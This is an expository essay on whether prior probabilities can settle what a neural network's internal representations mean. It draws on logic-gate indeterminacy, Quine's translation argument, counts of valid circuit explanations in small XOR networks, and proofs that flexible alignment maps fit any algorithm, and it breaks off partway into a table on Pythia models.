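# Whether Prior Probabilities Can Settle What a Neural Network's Representations Mean

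## What a network's internal state can mean, and what a probability over meanings can do

An artificial neural network is a computing system made of many simple units in layers, with a numerical weight on each connection between units. A unit multiplies each number it receives by the weight on the connection it came through, adds the products, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes on the result, called its activation. The activations of a whole layer form a list of numbers, or vector. An optimization algorithm, rather than a programmer, sets the weights by adjusting them over millions or billions of examples until the network performs its task well (Millière and Buckner 2026, *The Philosophy of Language Models*). An engineer can therefore read every number inside a trained network without knowing what any of them stands for.

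Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain AI systems in terms people can understand, look for such accounts. Often several incompatible accounts fit everything anyone can observe about the network. One response is to give each account a probability and keep the most probable. Whether this works depends on where the probabilities come from, and a device much smaller than any useful network can show why.

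### Representations and what gives them content

Machine learning researchers often call any pattern of activations a representation. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) reserves the word for internal entities that stand for something else, as the symbol "2" stands for the number two. A pattern of activity might stand for Paris or cats in the same way. The narrower sense is more useful here. An interpretation maps a system's internal states to what they mean or compute, and a decoder is a procedure that takes a representation and returns its supposed content. In *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, Lässig (2025) gives the example of a string of bits that one decoding scheme turns into a JPEG image and another into an MP3 audio file. The string itself does not determine which decoding is correct. Building a decoder into the system does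 not help, as Lässig points out in *Consciousness and Unambiguous Representations*, because a decoder only converts one encoding into another, and one can still ask what the new encoding is about.

Most philosophical theories of content appeal to the information a state carries, the use the system makes of it, or both. Suppose a language model has to continue "The keys to the cabinet", and some pattern of activations inside it represents the subject as plural. Millière and Buckner explain that researchers test for information by training a probe, a simple classifier, to predict from the activations whether the subject is singular or plural. To test for use, researchers remove that information from the activations and check whether the model's verbs stop agreeing with their subjects. According to Pohl, Walker and colleagues in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*,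 neuroscientists look for much the same evidence in brains. A neural response should carry information about a feature, and later processing should use that information.

Neither information nor use fully settles what a state means. Suppose flies usually set off a certain neuron in a frog, and bees occasionally do. On a pure information theory, the neuron means "fly or bee", so firing at a bee never counts as a mistake. Theorists repair this by appealing to what the neuron has the function of detecting, which they trace to its history of selection or, in a network, of training. Chalmers says that information accounts work well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as addition or democracy, and that use accounts handle abstract concepts better but "often leave many indeterminacies".

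### A gate with two readings

In *The Indeterminacy of Computation*, Fresco, Copeland and Wolf describe an electrical gate with two inputs and one output. Every voltage is either low (0.2 to 0.7 volts) or high (1.0 to 1.5 volts), and the output is high only when both inputs are high. To say what the gate computes, one has to specify which voltage counts as 1 (true) and which as 0 (false).

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | If high means 1 | If high means 0 |
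|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| low | high | low | 0, 1 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
| high | low | low | 1, 0 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
| high | high | high | 1, 1 gives 1 | 0, 0 gives 0 |

If high means 1, the gate computes AND, which yields 1 only when both inputs are 1. If high means 0, it computes OR, which yields 1 when at least one input is 1. These functions give different outputs when one input is 0 and the other is 1. A voltmeter can't show which one the gate computes, because both interpretations fit every voltage the gate will ever produce. A more precise meter or more measurements would only add detail to the voltages in the three left-hand columns. The same is true of networks, because a unit that adds two inputs and switches on only when both are on has the same table.

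The ambiguity has limits. Fresco and colleagues do not allow an interpreter to pair physical states with symbols at will, which would let any object compute anything. The list of physical inputs and outputs is a scientific hypothesis that can be wrong, and the labels must stay the same across all channels. Some functions are not ambiguous at all. Swapping 1 and 0 throughout the table for NOT gives NOT again, so a device that computes it has only one reading. Logicians call such functions self-dual, and they become rarer as the number of inputs grows. They make up 4 of the 16 functions on two inputs, but only one in 65,536 of the functions on five.

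The trouble can also arise without swapping two names. Suppose a device has low, middle and high voltages, and its output is high when both inputs are high, low when both are low, and middle otherwise. The device computes OR if middle and high both count as 1, and AND if middle and low both count as 0, even though high means 1 in both cases. The same problem arises with continuous quantities. A box whose output voltage is the sum of its two input voltages adds two numbers if the voltages stand for the numbers themselves, but multiplies them if the voltages stand for their logarithms. Fresco and colleagues argue that a neuron locusts use to detect approaching objects can likewise be described as either adding or multiplying.

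One could try to avoid choosing between AND and OR. The philosopher Joe Dewhurst proposes identifying a computation by its physical inputs and outputs, in this case the voltages themselves. A serious drawback is that an electrical AND gate and a hydraulic one would no longer compute the same function. One could also say that the gate computes "AND or OR", which is true but less informative than either reading alone. Fresco and colleagues prefer to look at what surrounds the device. That can work, but adding more circuitry is not enough, because exchanging 1 and 0 throughout the enlarged circuit gives a second consistent reading of the whole. The surroundings have to include something that fixes which voltage counts as true.

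### What Bayes' rule does with a tie

Suppose the surroundings are silent, and someone proposes to settle the matter by probability. Write A for the reading on which the gate computes AND, O for the reading on which it computes OR, and D for the measurements. A hypothesis has a prior probability before the evidence, P(A), and a posterior probability after it, P(A|D). The probability that the hypothesis gives to the evidence, P(D|A), is its likelihood. By Bayes' rule, P(A|D) = P(D|A) × P(A) / P(D), and the same holds for O. Dividing one equation by the other cancels P(D) and leaves the rule in its odds form:

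P(A|D) / P(O|D) = [P(D|A) / P(D|O)] × [P(A) / P(O)]

The posterior odds are the likelihood ratio times the prior odds. Normally, as evidence accumulates, the likelihood ratio comes to matter more than the prior. Suppose the prior is 0.8 for A and 0.2 for O, which gives odds of 4 to 1 for A, and each item of evidence is twice as probable under O as under A. Ten independent items multiply those odds by 1/1024, so O then has a probability above 0.99. Two people who started with quite different priors would nearly agree by then.

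With the gate, A and O give every measurement the same probability, so the likelihood ratio is always 1. The odds stay at 4 to 1, and the posterior equals the prior, 0.8 and 0.2, after any amount of data. If another person starts at 0.2 and 0.8, they stay there too, and no amount of data brings the two people closer to agreement.

The 0.8 can still be useful. If the gate came from a bin where four out of five gates follow the convention that high means 1, anyone betting on the gate should use 0.8. The support for that number comes from the other gates in the bin, and the measurements on this gate add none.

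### Ambiguity in bits

Lässig proposes to measure how ambiguous a representation is by the conditional entropy H(I|R), where I ranges over the possible interpretations and R is the representation. Entropy is a measure of uncertainty: it is highest when many possibilities are equally probable and zero when one of them is certain. Conditional entropy is the average uncertainty about one variable that remains once the value of another is known. In full,

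H(I|R) = − Σ p(r) Σ p(i|r) log₂ p(i|r)

where the outer sum runs over the states r of the representation and the inner sum over the interpretations i. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin.

For the gate, I has two values, A and O, and whatever the voltages are, the probabilities of A and O are what they were before. Under an even prior,

H(I|R) = −(0.5 log₂ 0.5 + 0.5 log₂ 0.5) = 1 bit.

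Under the prior of 0.8 and 0.2,

H(I|R) = −(0.8 log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2) ≈ 0.26 + 0.46 = 0.72 bits.

The number fell even though the gate did not change. With the same wires and voltages, a prior of 0.99 and 0.01 would lower it to 0.08 bits, and certainty would lower it to zero. A low value also does not show which reading is correct, since an engineer who assigns 0.8 to OR gets 0.72 bits too. The mutual information, the amount by which knowing R reduces the uncertainty about I, is zero under every one of these priors.

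The result also depends on which readings are candidates. If inputs and outputs could follow different conventions, the negations of AND and OR would be included, and an even prior over the four readings would give 2 bits. Lässig concedes that H(I|R) is not computable without further assumptions, partly because the set of all possible interpretations is intractable. The experiments that estimate it in small image classifiers fix a short list of candidates in advance. These points do not count against the formula itself, which measures the spread of a probability distribution over readings, but its result is only as well justified as that distribution.

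### Ignorance, underdetermination and indeterminacy

A probability of 0.8 can reflect different kinds of uncertainty. The least serious is the kind that more data would resolve. Pohl and colleagues imagine experimenters looking for a brain response to the ripeness of apples. In the variety they use, red apples tend to be ripe and green ones unripe, so a response to colour would look like a response to ripeness. The experimenters can fix this by switching to a variety that can be both green and ripe. The two hypotheses then predict different responses, so their likelihoods diverge and the prior soon stops mattering.

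Now suppose that the gate comes from a scrapped machine whose blueprint is lost. The designer decided whether high would mean 1 or 0, and if designers' decisions fix what their devices compute, then one reading is right. We cannot tell which by measuring the voltages. This is a case of underdetermination, in which the available evidence does not settle the question even though there may be a fact of the matter. Settling it would take evidence of the designer's decision, which may be permanently lost.

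In the third predicament, indeterminacy, no fact decides the question. Fresco and colleagues hold that the gate, considered alone, is in this predicament, since neither labelling is privileged over the other. They quote the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who says brains are worse off than machines because there is "no Designer to interview, no blueprint to consult". A trained network falls between the two, because its developers chose the task and what the outputs mean, but nobody chose what a unit in a middle layer would stand for.

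Bayes' rule gives the same result for underdetermination and indeterminacy. In both cases the likelihoods are equal, so the posterior stays at 0.8. With the lost blueprint, 0.8 is the probability of a claim that is either true or false. But when there is no fact about which meaning is correct, it is hard to say what 0.8 is the probability of.

The idea that meaning might be indeterminate comes from the philosopher W. V. Quine, who in 1960 imagined a translator faced with a wholly unknown language. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains the argument. A rabbit runs past and a native speaker calls out "Gavagai". The translator writes down "rabbit" and tests the guess by asking "Gavagai?" when other animals appear. The speaker assents when they are rabbits and dissents when one is an owl. A second translator could instead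 write down "undetached rabbit part" or "time-slice of a rabbit". Each of these is present exactly when a rabbit is, so the speaker's answers fit all three translations equally well.

Pointing to an ear and then to a foot and asking whether this gavagai is the same as that one does not settle which dictionary is right. The question is in the native language, and the phrase that the first translator takes for "is the same as" may mean "is part of the same rabbit as", so the speaker's "yes" fits both dictionaries. Critics such as Gareth Evans and Jerry Fodor have tried to improve the test. Defenders reply that the dictionary can always be changed elsewhere to fit the result, though the translations then look odd or unnatural.

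So far this shows only that behaviour underdetermines translation. The linguist Noam Chomsky objected that evidence underdetermines physics too, and nobody infers that there is no fact about tables and trees. Quine replied that translation is underdetermined in a further way. Even a complete theory of the physical world, which would settle every physical fact, would be compatible with all the rival translations, so no fact would remain to make one of them correct. This reply assumes that only physical facts could make a translation correct, and Quine took the relevant ones to be facts about observable behaviour. Someone who thinks that the inside of the speaker's head counts can reject that premise. For networks, this objection is less promising than it sounds, because researchers can already inspect every weight and activation, and the gate had no hidden parts either.

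Quine accepted that translation is possible in practice. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the translator chooses "rabbit" because she treats the speaker as a rational person who believes in rabbits as she does, and because conversation then goes smoothly. In terms of probability, she has a prior with most of its weight on "rabbit". This prior is useful to her, but on Quine's view there is no fact about what the speaker means that could make it correct. Donald Davidson and David Lewis later extended the problem from words to everything a person believes and wants.

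If no measurement can count against a prior over meanings, the prior needs some other justification. For the gate from the bin, counting the other gates is enough. For a unit in the middle of a trained network, there is no such bin, and someone would have to say what similar units mean before counting them. The assigning function, which gives the candidate interpretations their probabilities, can be a formula, a person, or another trained model. If it is a trained model, its output of 0.8 is itself an activation, which can be read as the probability of AND under one convention and the probability of OR under the opposite convention.

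## A small XOR network with tens of thousands of valid explanations

The AND/OR gate is a single component, so all the evidence about it comes from its inputs and outputs. A network also has units in between that can be inspected. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether inspecting all of them leaves only one explanation that fits, using networks small enough for a computer to check the candidate explanations one by one.

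Their main example is a network that computes XOR, or "exclusive or", which yields 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network has two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, and one output. An explanation must state which simpler logic gates the network combines to get XOR and which units act as those gates. Two explanations are incompatible if they name different gates or assign the same gates to different units.

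### Finding a circuit and then reading it

Many researchers first look for a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour by itself, and then interpret its units. Méloux and colleagues tested every candidate circuit in the XOR network by removing all other units and connections and running what was left on the XOR data. They found 85 circuits that made no mistakes.

They then interpreted each circuit, working from the inputs to the output. For each unit, they listed the ways to set a threshold so that activations above it count as 1 and those below it as 0. Each threshold turns the unit into a logic gate. An interpretation of the whole circuit is valid if every gate matches its unit's activations and the gates together compute XOR. The circuits had 535.8 valid interpretations on average, or 45,543 in all.

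This count leaves out the ambiguity of the AND/OR gate, because higher activations always count as 1. It also leaves out readings in which several units together act as one gate, so the true number is higher.

A second XOR network of the same size shows where so many readings come from. It had 59 perfect circuits and 114,230 readings. One of the circuits, with two units in each hidden layer, has 24 readings, including these three. (NAND is 0 only when both inputs are 1, and NOR is 1 only when both are 0.)

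| Unit | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a (first layer) | NAND of the inputs | NAND of the inputs | NOR of the inputs |
| b (first layer) | NOR of the inputs | NOR of the inputs | NAND of the inputs |
| c (second layer) | 0 only if a is 1 and b is 0 | 0 only if a is 1 and b is 0 | 0 only if b is 1 and a is 0 |
| d (second layer) | a or b | a but not b | b but not a |
| output | not c | same as d | same as d |

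All three readings give XOR, which is 1 exactly when NAND is 1 and NOR is 0. But they differ on what unit a computes. Its activation is highest when both inputs are 0, lowest when both are 1, and in between when the inputs differ. A line at −0.003 groups the middle level with the top one and makes the unit NAND. A line at 0.321 groups the middle level with the bottom one and makes it NOR. The device with low, middle and high voltages had the same ambiguity.

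Other readings differ only about situations that never arise. If a is NAND and b is NOR, then a is never 0 while b is 1, so c can be read as any gate that fits the other three combinations. The 24 readings form six groups if we put together those that agree on every unit's value for all four inputs. An experimenter could try to choose within a group by forcing a and b into the missing combination and watching c. Choosing between the two lines for unit a would require finding out whether the rest of the network treats a's top two levels alike.

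### Choosing an algorithm and then locating it

The opposite strategy includes such a test. Researchers start with an algorithm and search the network for units that behave like the algorithm's parts. For XOR, one candidate algorithm computes OR and NAND and combines the results with AND. Another computes "first input but not second" and "second but not first" and combines the results with OR.

Suppose someone proposes that a certain unit corresponds to the NAND gate in the candidate algorithm that combines OR and NAND. On the inputs 0 and 1, NAND is 1. On 1 and 1, NAND and the algorithm's output are both 0. If we run the algorithm on 1 and 1 but set NAND to its value from 0 and 1, the output changes to 1. The network's output should also change to 1 when we run it on 1 and 1 but replace the unit's activation with its activation from 0 and 1. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the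 share of such swaps after which the network and the algorithm agree. The four possible inputs give 16 pairs for each gate, and a perfect mapping has an IIA of 1, meaning that the network and the algorithm agree on every pair.

Méloux and colleagues tested only these two algorithms on their main example and found 159 perfect mappings, including some for each. In the second network, they tried all 56 XOR formulas up to a certain depth. Four had perfect mappings, 12 in total. Some of the 12 differ only in swapping a gate for its negation, but others place a gate in a different unit. For example, with NAND in the same place, either of two units can serve as OR. The stricter test therefore leaves far fewer candidates, but still more than one. The result also depends on keeping the mappings simple, since sufficiently flexible ones can make almost any algorithm fit almost any network.

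### Larger networks and harder tasks

Larger networks had far more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one circuit reading. The circuit figures are lower bounds because the search skipped the densest circuits.

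When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several gates at once from the same two inputs, the number of explanations per gate fell as the number of gates rose to four, then did not change significantly with more. Longer training had little effect on the number of explanations. Even untrained networks that computed a gate by chance had several explanations.

The largest test used a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. It was too big to search completely, so the researchers searched only its last layers and found 3,209 valid circuits there. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers can continue through each of these, so the whole network has either no valid circuit or at least 3,209.

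### Adding a prior

All 45,543 readings of the first XOR network fit the data perfectly, so Bayes' rule leaves their relative probabilities where the prior put them. Under a uniform prior each has probability 1/45,543, and the representational ambiguity is

H(I|R) = log₂ 45,543 ≈ 15.5 bits.

A natural improvement is to favour readings with fewer gates. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of the readings use four gates and the other 45,443 use five, and that the extra gate multiplies a reading's prior probability by f. The four-gate readings then have a combined probability of 100 / (100 + 45,443 f).

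| Factor f for the extra gate | Probability that some four-gate reading is right | Bits remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no penalty) | 0.2% | 15.5 |
| 1/2 | 0.4% | 15.5 |
| 1/1,024 | 69% | 10.2 |
| 1/1,048,576 | 99.96% | 6.7 |

A mild penalty barely reduces the ambiguity, because the longer readings are so numerous. A severe one removes them, but it can't lower the ambiguity below log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, because the 100 short readings all receive the same penalty and end up with a probability of about 1% each. In general, if N readings tie for shortest, even an unlimited penalty leaves log₂ N bits of ambiguity.

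Such ties occur in the circuit with 24 readings. Reading 1 uses four gates that affect the output, while Readings 2 and 3 use three, the fewest of any reading. A penalty per gate therefore counts against Reading 1 but doesn't separate Readings 2 and 3, which build XOR from the same three gates but differ in which unit is NAND and which is NOR. Counting units instead of gates would tie all 24 readings, and how to measure simplicity is a separate problem.

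Méloux and colleagues doubt that Occam's razor, preferring the simpler hypothesis, can solve the problem. They ask whether one should dismiss an entirely different explanation because it needs one more node, and report that neither simplicity nor sparsity singled out one explanation in their experiments. Their question also applies when explanations are not tied. A penalty of 1/1,024 per gate is justified only if training produces four-gate solutions that much more often, and we again have no collection of already interpreted networks in which to count them.

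### Two explanations that a symmetry exchanges

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a small example of a tie between explanations that no reasonable prior can break. An input X is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy X, and the output is A OR B, which always equals X. Testing a circuit means setting the nodes outside it to 0. The circuits containing only A, only B, and both nodes all reproduce the output perfectly. A prior that favors the smallest circuit rules out the one with both nodes but leaves a tie between A and B.

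The proof that the tie will remain takes four steps.

1. Exchanging A and B leaves the network exactly as it was, since both nodes copy X and "A OR B" is the same function as "B OR A". The exchange turns the A circuit into the B circuit.
2. The two circuits therefore predict the same output for every input, and their likelihood ratio is 1.
3. A prior respects the symmetry if it gives any circuit the same probability as its exchanged counterpart. Under such a prior, the prior odds of A against B are also 1.
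4. By Bayes' rule the posterior odds are 1 × 1 = 1. Neither circuit can ever be more probable than the other.

The proof holds whether the prior depends on the number of nodes, the number of connections, or any other feature that the exchange preserves. To favour A, a prior would have to depend on something like the order in which someone wrote down the nodes, which has nothing to do with how the network works.

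Trained networks are rarely this symmetrical. In the 24-reading circuit, units a and b have different activations, so a prior could prefer, for example, the reading whose dividing lines leave the widest gaps. The proof would then not apply, but someone would have to argue that wide gaps have something to do with what a unit stands for.

Further evidence can identify the right circuit when the prior picks a wrong one. If A is set to 1 while X is 0, the network outputs 1, but the B circuit ignores A and predicts 0. Setting B to 1 refutes the A circuit in the same way. Only the circuit with both nodes survives, and the preference for small circuits had ruled it out. If the prior had only made that circuit less probable, the new evidence would have outweighed it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that in large networks nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the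 candidates. It recommends reporting all the explanations that fit, rather than an arbitrary one, until someone finds those interventions.

### Virtues other than simplicity

Scientists do not choose theories by simplicity alone. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, draw on the philosophy of science for a longer list of explanatory virtues, which they define as features that make an explanation more likely to be true. Their starting point is a real dispute, in which two research teams explained how the same model performed the same algorithmic task and proposed mechanisms that contradict each other. Besides simplicity, they give most weight to fruitfulness and to being hard to vary. An explanation is fruitful if it predicts data that its author did not have. It is hard to vary if small changes to it make it worse, which they express as a local maximum of

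log P(data | explanation) − complexity.

All the XOR readings fit perfectly, so the first term is the same for each. They can differ only in complexity, and some still tie. In the two-node example, the A circuit and the B circuit are both local maxima, because removing the circuit's node ruins the fit and adding the other node increases complexity without improving the fit.

Fruitfulness is more promising, because explanations that agree on all the data so far may predict different results for the next experiment. But that experiment would then distinguish them through the likelihoods, not the prior. Other virtues on the list, such as accounting for many behaviours with the same components, could break ties between equally simple explanations, but not between two explanations that a symmetry exchanges, since both would get the same score.

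Ayonrinde and Jaburi see promise in compact proofs, a method that turns an explanation into a mathematical guarantee about the model's accuracy. A better explanation should allow a tighter guarantee with a shorter proof. That gives a practical reason to value simplicity, though nobody yet knows how to apply the method to large models. They also acknowledge that how to define simplicity for interpretability is still an open question.

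A bolder reply is that one answer is right, whether or not our methods can find it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that a network which generalises well contains an "ur-explanation", an ideal account of its behaviour in terms of the structures it has learned. They reason that if an explanation correctly predicts what happens at every layer, it would be a miracle if it did not at least roughly match the ur-explanation. The XOR network weakens this argument, because tens of thousands of readings match its activations at every step, so such a match is no miracle. A stricter test would require an explanation to predict the exact activations, not just which side of a line they fall on, but a complete list of the weights would pass that test and explain very little.

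### Whether one explanation is needed

Perhaps an explanation doesn't need to be unique. Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic view that an explanation only has to be useful, for instance by letting people predict or control what the model does. An engineer with this view could pick any of the 45,543 readings, since all of them correctly predict the network's output on the four XOR inputs.

An explanation that has passed every previous test can still fail when an engineer uses it for something new. Suppose the engineer adopts the A circuit in the two-node example and wants to switch off the output. According to the A circuit, setting A to 0 will do this, but when X is 1, B keeps the output at 1.

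Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, respond to a proposal by Neel Nanda and colleagues to judge interpretability research by its success on well-chosen test tasks. They argue that success on a test task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would do equally well on that task but fail at the real goal. They cite methods that detect concepts accurately in one set of data but fail when the data change. The pragmatist therefore doesn't need a unique explanation, but does need to rule out rivals that would lead to different results in the intended use. If two explanations would never lead to different results in any such use, choosing between them, by a prior or otherwise, has no practical consequences.

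### Language models

Findings from a network with six hidden units may not apply to language models, and nobody can list every explanation of one. Two studies from 2026 instead measure how much the explanations vary.

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, tested GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, on the standard task of completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Mahale searched for the responsible circuit under 15,840 combinations of settings, all based on published practice, and 7,561 of them yielded a circuit. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement, of the sort a company might file under the EU's AI Act, about which layers contribute most and how many components are involved. Two randomly chosen combinations led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement, at 41.1%,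 described a widely distributed set of components in the early layers, and the second most common, at 28.5%, described a small set in the late layers.

Part of this variation comes from the size of the circuits. When size was held fixed and left out of the statement, disagreement fell to 27.1%, and the circuits were more consistent than random ones of equal size. They also behaved differently, since two circuits agreed on which sentences they completed correctly hardly more often than chance would predict. Unlike the 85 XOR circuits, they are therefore not equally perfect rivals, and better tests might eliminate many of them. For now, an analyst who runs one combination of settings and reports the result in effect gives one circuit a probability of 1. The settings act as the function that assigns this probability, and the most influential setting is the metric used to score the circuits.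 The study covers only one model and one task.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) examines small groups of units in three newer models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. When asked who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*, the models answer "Scar", which requires identifying the main character as Simba. Yavuz chose 12 units and overwrote their activations with those from a simpler question whose answer is "Simba". Across a set of similar two-step questions, this made the models prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, while overwriting 12 random units never did.

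Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. A few units were usually enough to change the preferred answer. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no unit in common could each change it, much as A and B could each produce the output in the two-node network. This was more common when the model had been less sure of its original answer, though Yavuz chose the cutoff for that comparison after seeing some of the data.

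In an earlier experiment in the same study, Yavuz found a group of 12 units that affected a smaller model's answers about capital cities, but no evidence that the units carried anything specific to the question. Setting them to zero weakened correct answers by 27%, while replacing their activations with those from questions about other capitals changed almost nothing. The units had nearly the same activation whatever the question was. This control counted against the interpretation that the units carried information about the cities, without requiring a prior.

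## Maps that fit any algorithm to any network

The counts for the XOR networks depended on allowing only simple mappings between gates and units. In the 1980s, philosophers saw what can happen without such a limit when they asked whether a rock can run a program.

### Rocks and walls

Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary physical object implements every finite-state automaton, an abstract machine with a fixed list of states and rules for which state follows which. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) reconstructs the argument for a rock between 12:00 and 12:07. Radiation and gravity from its surroundings keep changing the rock slightly, so it is never in exactly the same physical state twice. Call its states during the seven minutes s1 to s7, and take an automaton that alternates between A and B. If A corresponds to "s1, s3, s5 or s7" and B to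 "s2, s4 or s6", the rock goes through the sequence ABABABA, as the automaton requires. The same method works for any other automaton that takes no input. Putnam took this as a reason to reject the view that having a mind is a matter of implementing the right automaton, since rocks would then have minds.

John Searle made a similar claim in a 1990 lecture. In the circulated text, Searle (2002), *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, he argues that the wall behind him implements the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same structure as the program. Searle accepted that a stricter definition of computation could probably exclude the wall, but thought this would not help because "syntax is not intrinsic to physics", meaning that a physical state counts as a 0 or a 1 only because someone treats it as one.

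Chalmers objects that Putnam's mapping covers only what happened in those seven minutes. A system that implements the automaton must go from A to B whenever it is in A, even in different weather, and must have the right transitions for states it never entered. Putnam's construction reproduces one run of the automaton, which is a much weaker result. Chalmers does not rely on the objection that "s1, s3, s5 or s7" is an unnatural state, because there seems to be no objective distinction between natural and unnatural states that could support it. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, replies by defending the weaker, single-run result for every open system over a finite period.

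Requiring the right counterfactuals excludes less than one might expect. Suppose the rock contains a clock, which goes through a fixed sequence of states whatever happens around it, and a dial, which stays in whatever position someone sets. Each dial position can then stand for a run from a different starting state, and every transition holds reliably. To implement an automaton that takes inputs, the rock also needs a record of all the inputs so far. With a dial and such a record, a machine that always outputs 0 also implements an automaton that works out whether each input is a prime number and then outputs 0 either way.

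To exclude such cases, Chalmers requires the automaton's state to be a list of components. Each component must correspond to a separate region of the physical system, and the system's transitions must match the automaton's for every combination of component states. Spurious implementations remain possible in principle, but each component would have to store the entire previous state. A system with three components would therefore triple in size at every step and be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as large after 100 steps.

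Chalmers points out that if components did not have to correspond to separate regions, each could correspond to an arbitrary function of the whole system, and the requirement would be no stronger than the one for automata without components. Separate regions are hard to require in neural networks, because training tends to spread information over many overlapping units.

### Causal abstraction

For such systems, *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) defines implementation using the theory of causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if a mapping from network states to algorithm states preserves the effects of interventions. Changing the network and then mapping the result to the algorithm must give the same state as mapping the change first and then making it in the algorithm. In earlier work, Geiger and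 other coauthors looked for groups of units that matched the variables of a simple algorithm and found none, but they did find the variables after rotating a layer's activation space.

An alignment map is an invertible function φ that re-describes a layer's activations as an equally long list of new coordinates, some of which stand for the algorithm's variables. To intervene on a variable, a researcher applies φ, replaces the variable's coordinates with those from another input, and applies the inverse, φ⁻¹, to get activations that the rest of the network can process.

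Suppose a variable corresponds to the sum of two units, and φ turns the activations (h₁, h₂) into (h₁ + h₂, h₁ − h₂). If one input gives the activations (3, 1) and another gives (0, 2), their coordinates are (4, 2) and (2, −2). Replacing the first input's sum with the second's gives (2, 2), which φ⁻¹ turns into the activations (2, 0), a pair that neither input produces by itself. Researchers calculate interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) from such swaps, as for the XOR networks.

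In this example φ is linear, because each new coordinate is a weighted sum of activations. Most researchers use linear maps, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require them.

### A proof that every algorithm fits

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved, under five assumptions, that if φ can be any invertible function, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that performs the task.

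1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. Strings of text and digital images are countable.
2. Different inputs give different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. For every layer and every possible answer, some activations in that layer lead the network to give that answer.
4. The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own coordinate, in the order in which the algorithm computes them, with at least one coordinate to spare in each layer.
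5. The network gives the right answer on every input.

Sutter and colleagues also proved that a transformer, the type of network behind language models, almost surely keeps different inputs distinct if its weights are random and rounding is ignored. Some networks cannot produce every answer in theory, but language models seem able to in practice.

The XOR task shows how the proof works. Suppose the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11 are numbered 1 to 4, and a layer has two units. Because each input produces a different set of activations, φ can map the activations for input 1 to the coordinates (1, 1), those for input 2 to (2, 2), and so on. Either coordinate alone then identifies the input.

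Suppose the algorithm combines NAND and OR with AND, and the first coordinate stands for NAND. To run the network on 11 with the NAND value from 01, a researcher changes (4, 4) to (2, 4). The output should be 1, because NAND of 01 and OR of 11 are both 1. No input has the coordinates (2, 4), so we can define φ⁻¹ to map them to unused activations that make the rest of the network output 1. Choosing activations that produce the algorithm's output for all 12 mixed pairs gives an IIA of 1, since the other four pairs are the original inputs, which the network already gets right.

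The construction also works for the algorithm built from "first input but not second" and "second but not first", and for a network with different weights. The full proof repeats it layer by layer. Because the inputs are countable and the real numbers are not, there are always enough coordinates to identify every input and enough unused activations to produce every answer. The construction doesn't depend on how the network computes its own answers, because φ⁻¹ already contains the algorithm's answers.

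In Chalmers's terms, the map φ lets a component correspond to an arbitrary function of a whole layer. Geiger and colleagues describe the theorem as a stronger triviality argument than Putnam's because it applies even to accounts that require the right causal structure.

### What trained maps can do

A map can exist without anyone being able to find it, so Sutter and colleagues trained three kinds. The identity map leaves the activations unchanged, and researchers look for units that match the algorithm's variables. The linear map can rotate a layer's activations. The non-linear map is an invertible neural network, and enlarging it can make it more flexible.

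In the hierarchical equality task, the input is two pairs of objects, each object a list of four numbers. The answer is yes if the objects match within both pairs or within neither. A small trained network got more than 99% of cases right. Sutter and colleagues tried to match the network to three algorithms. The first checks each pair and compares the results. The second checks only the first pair before working out the answer. The third copies the first object and then works out the answer in a single step.

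Identity maps generally did worst. In the early layers, linear maps matched the two algorithms that check pairs, but their IIA fell substantially in the third layer, which might suggest that the variables are no longer there. Non-linear maps gave near-perfect IIA for both algorithms in every layer. The algorithm that copies the first object stayed at about 50% with every kind of map, although the layers seem to contain the information it needs. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their non-linear maps were too small to fit this algorithm.

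The most flexible maps exceeded 80% IIA on networks with random weights, even though these networks cannot do the task and so fall outside the theorem.

The results for language models were more extreme. They came from Pythia, a family of models available in several sizes and at many stages of training. The models had to complete a sentence with the right one of two names, the same task on which Mahale tested GPT-2 small. The algorithm's single variable records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task. Yet flexible maps reached near-perfect IIA in untrained models of every size, including the two smaller ones that never learned it. Those two matched the algorithm less well after full training than before training.

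The largest model began to do the task at around training step 3,000. What happened before and after that step looked different depending on the map used.

| Alignment map | IIA in the model with 410 million parameters |
|---|---|
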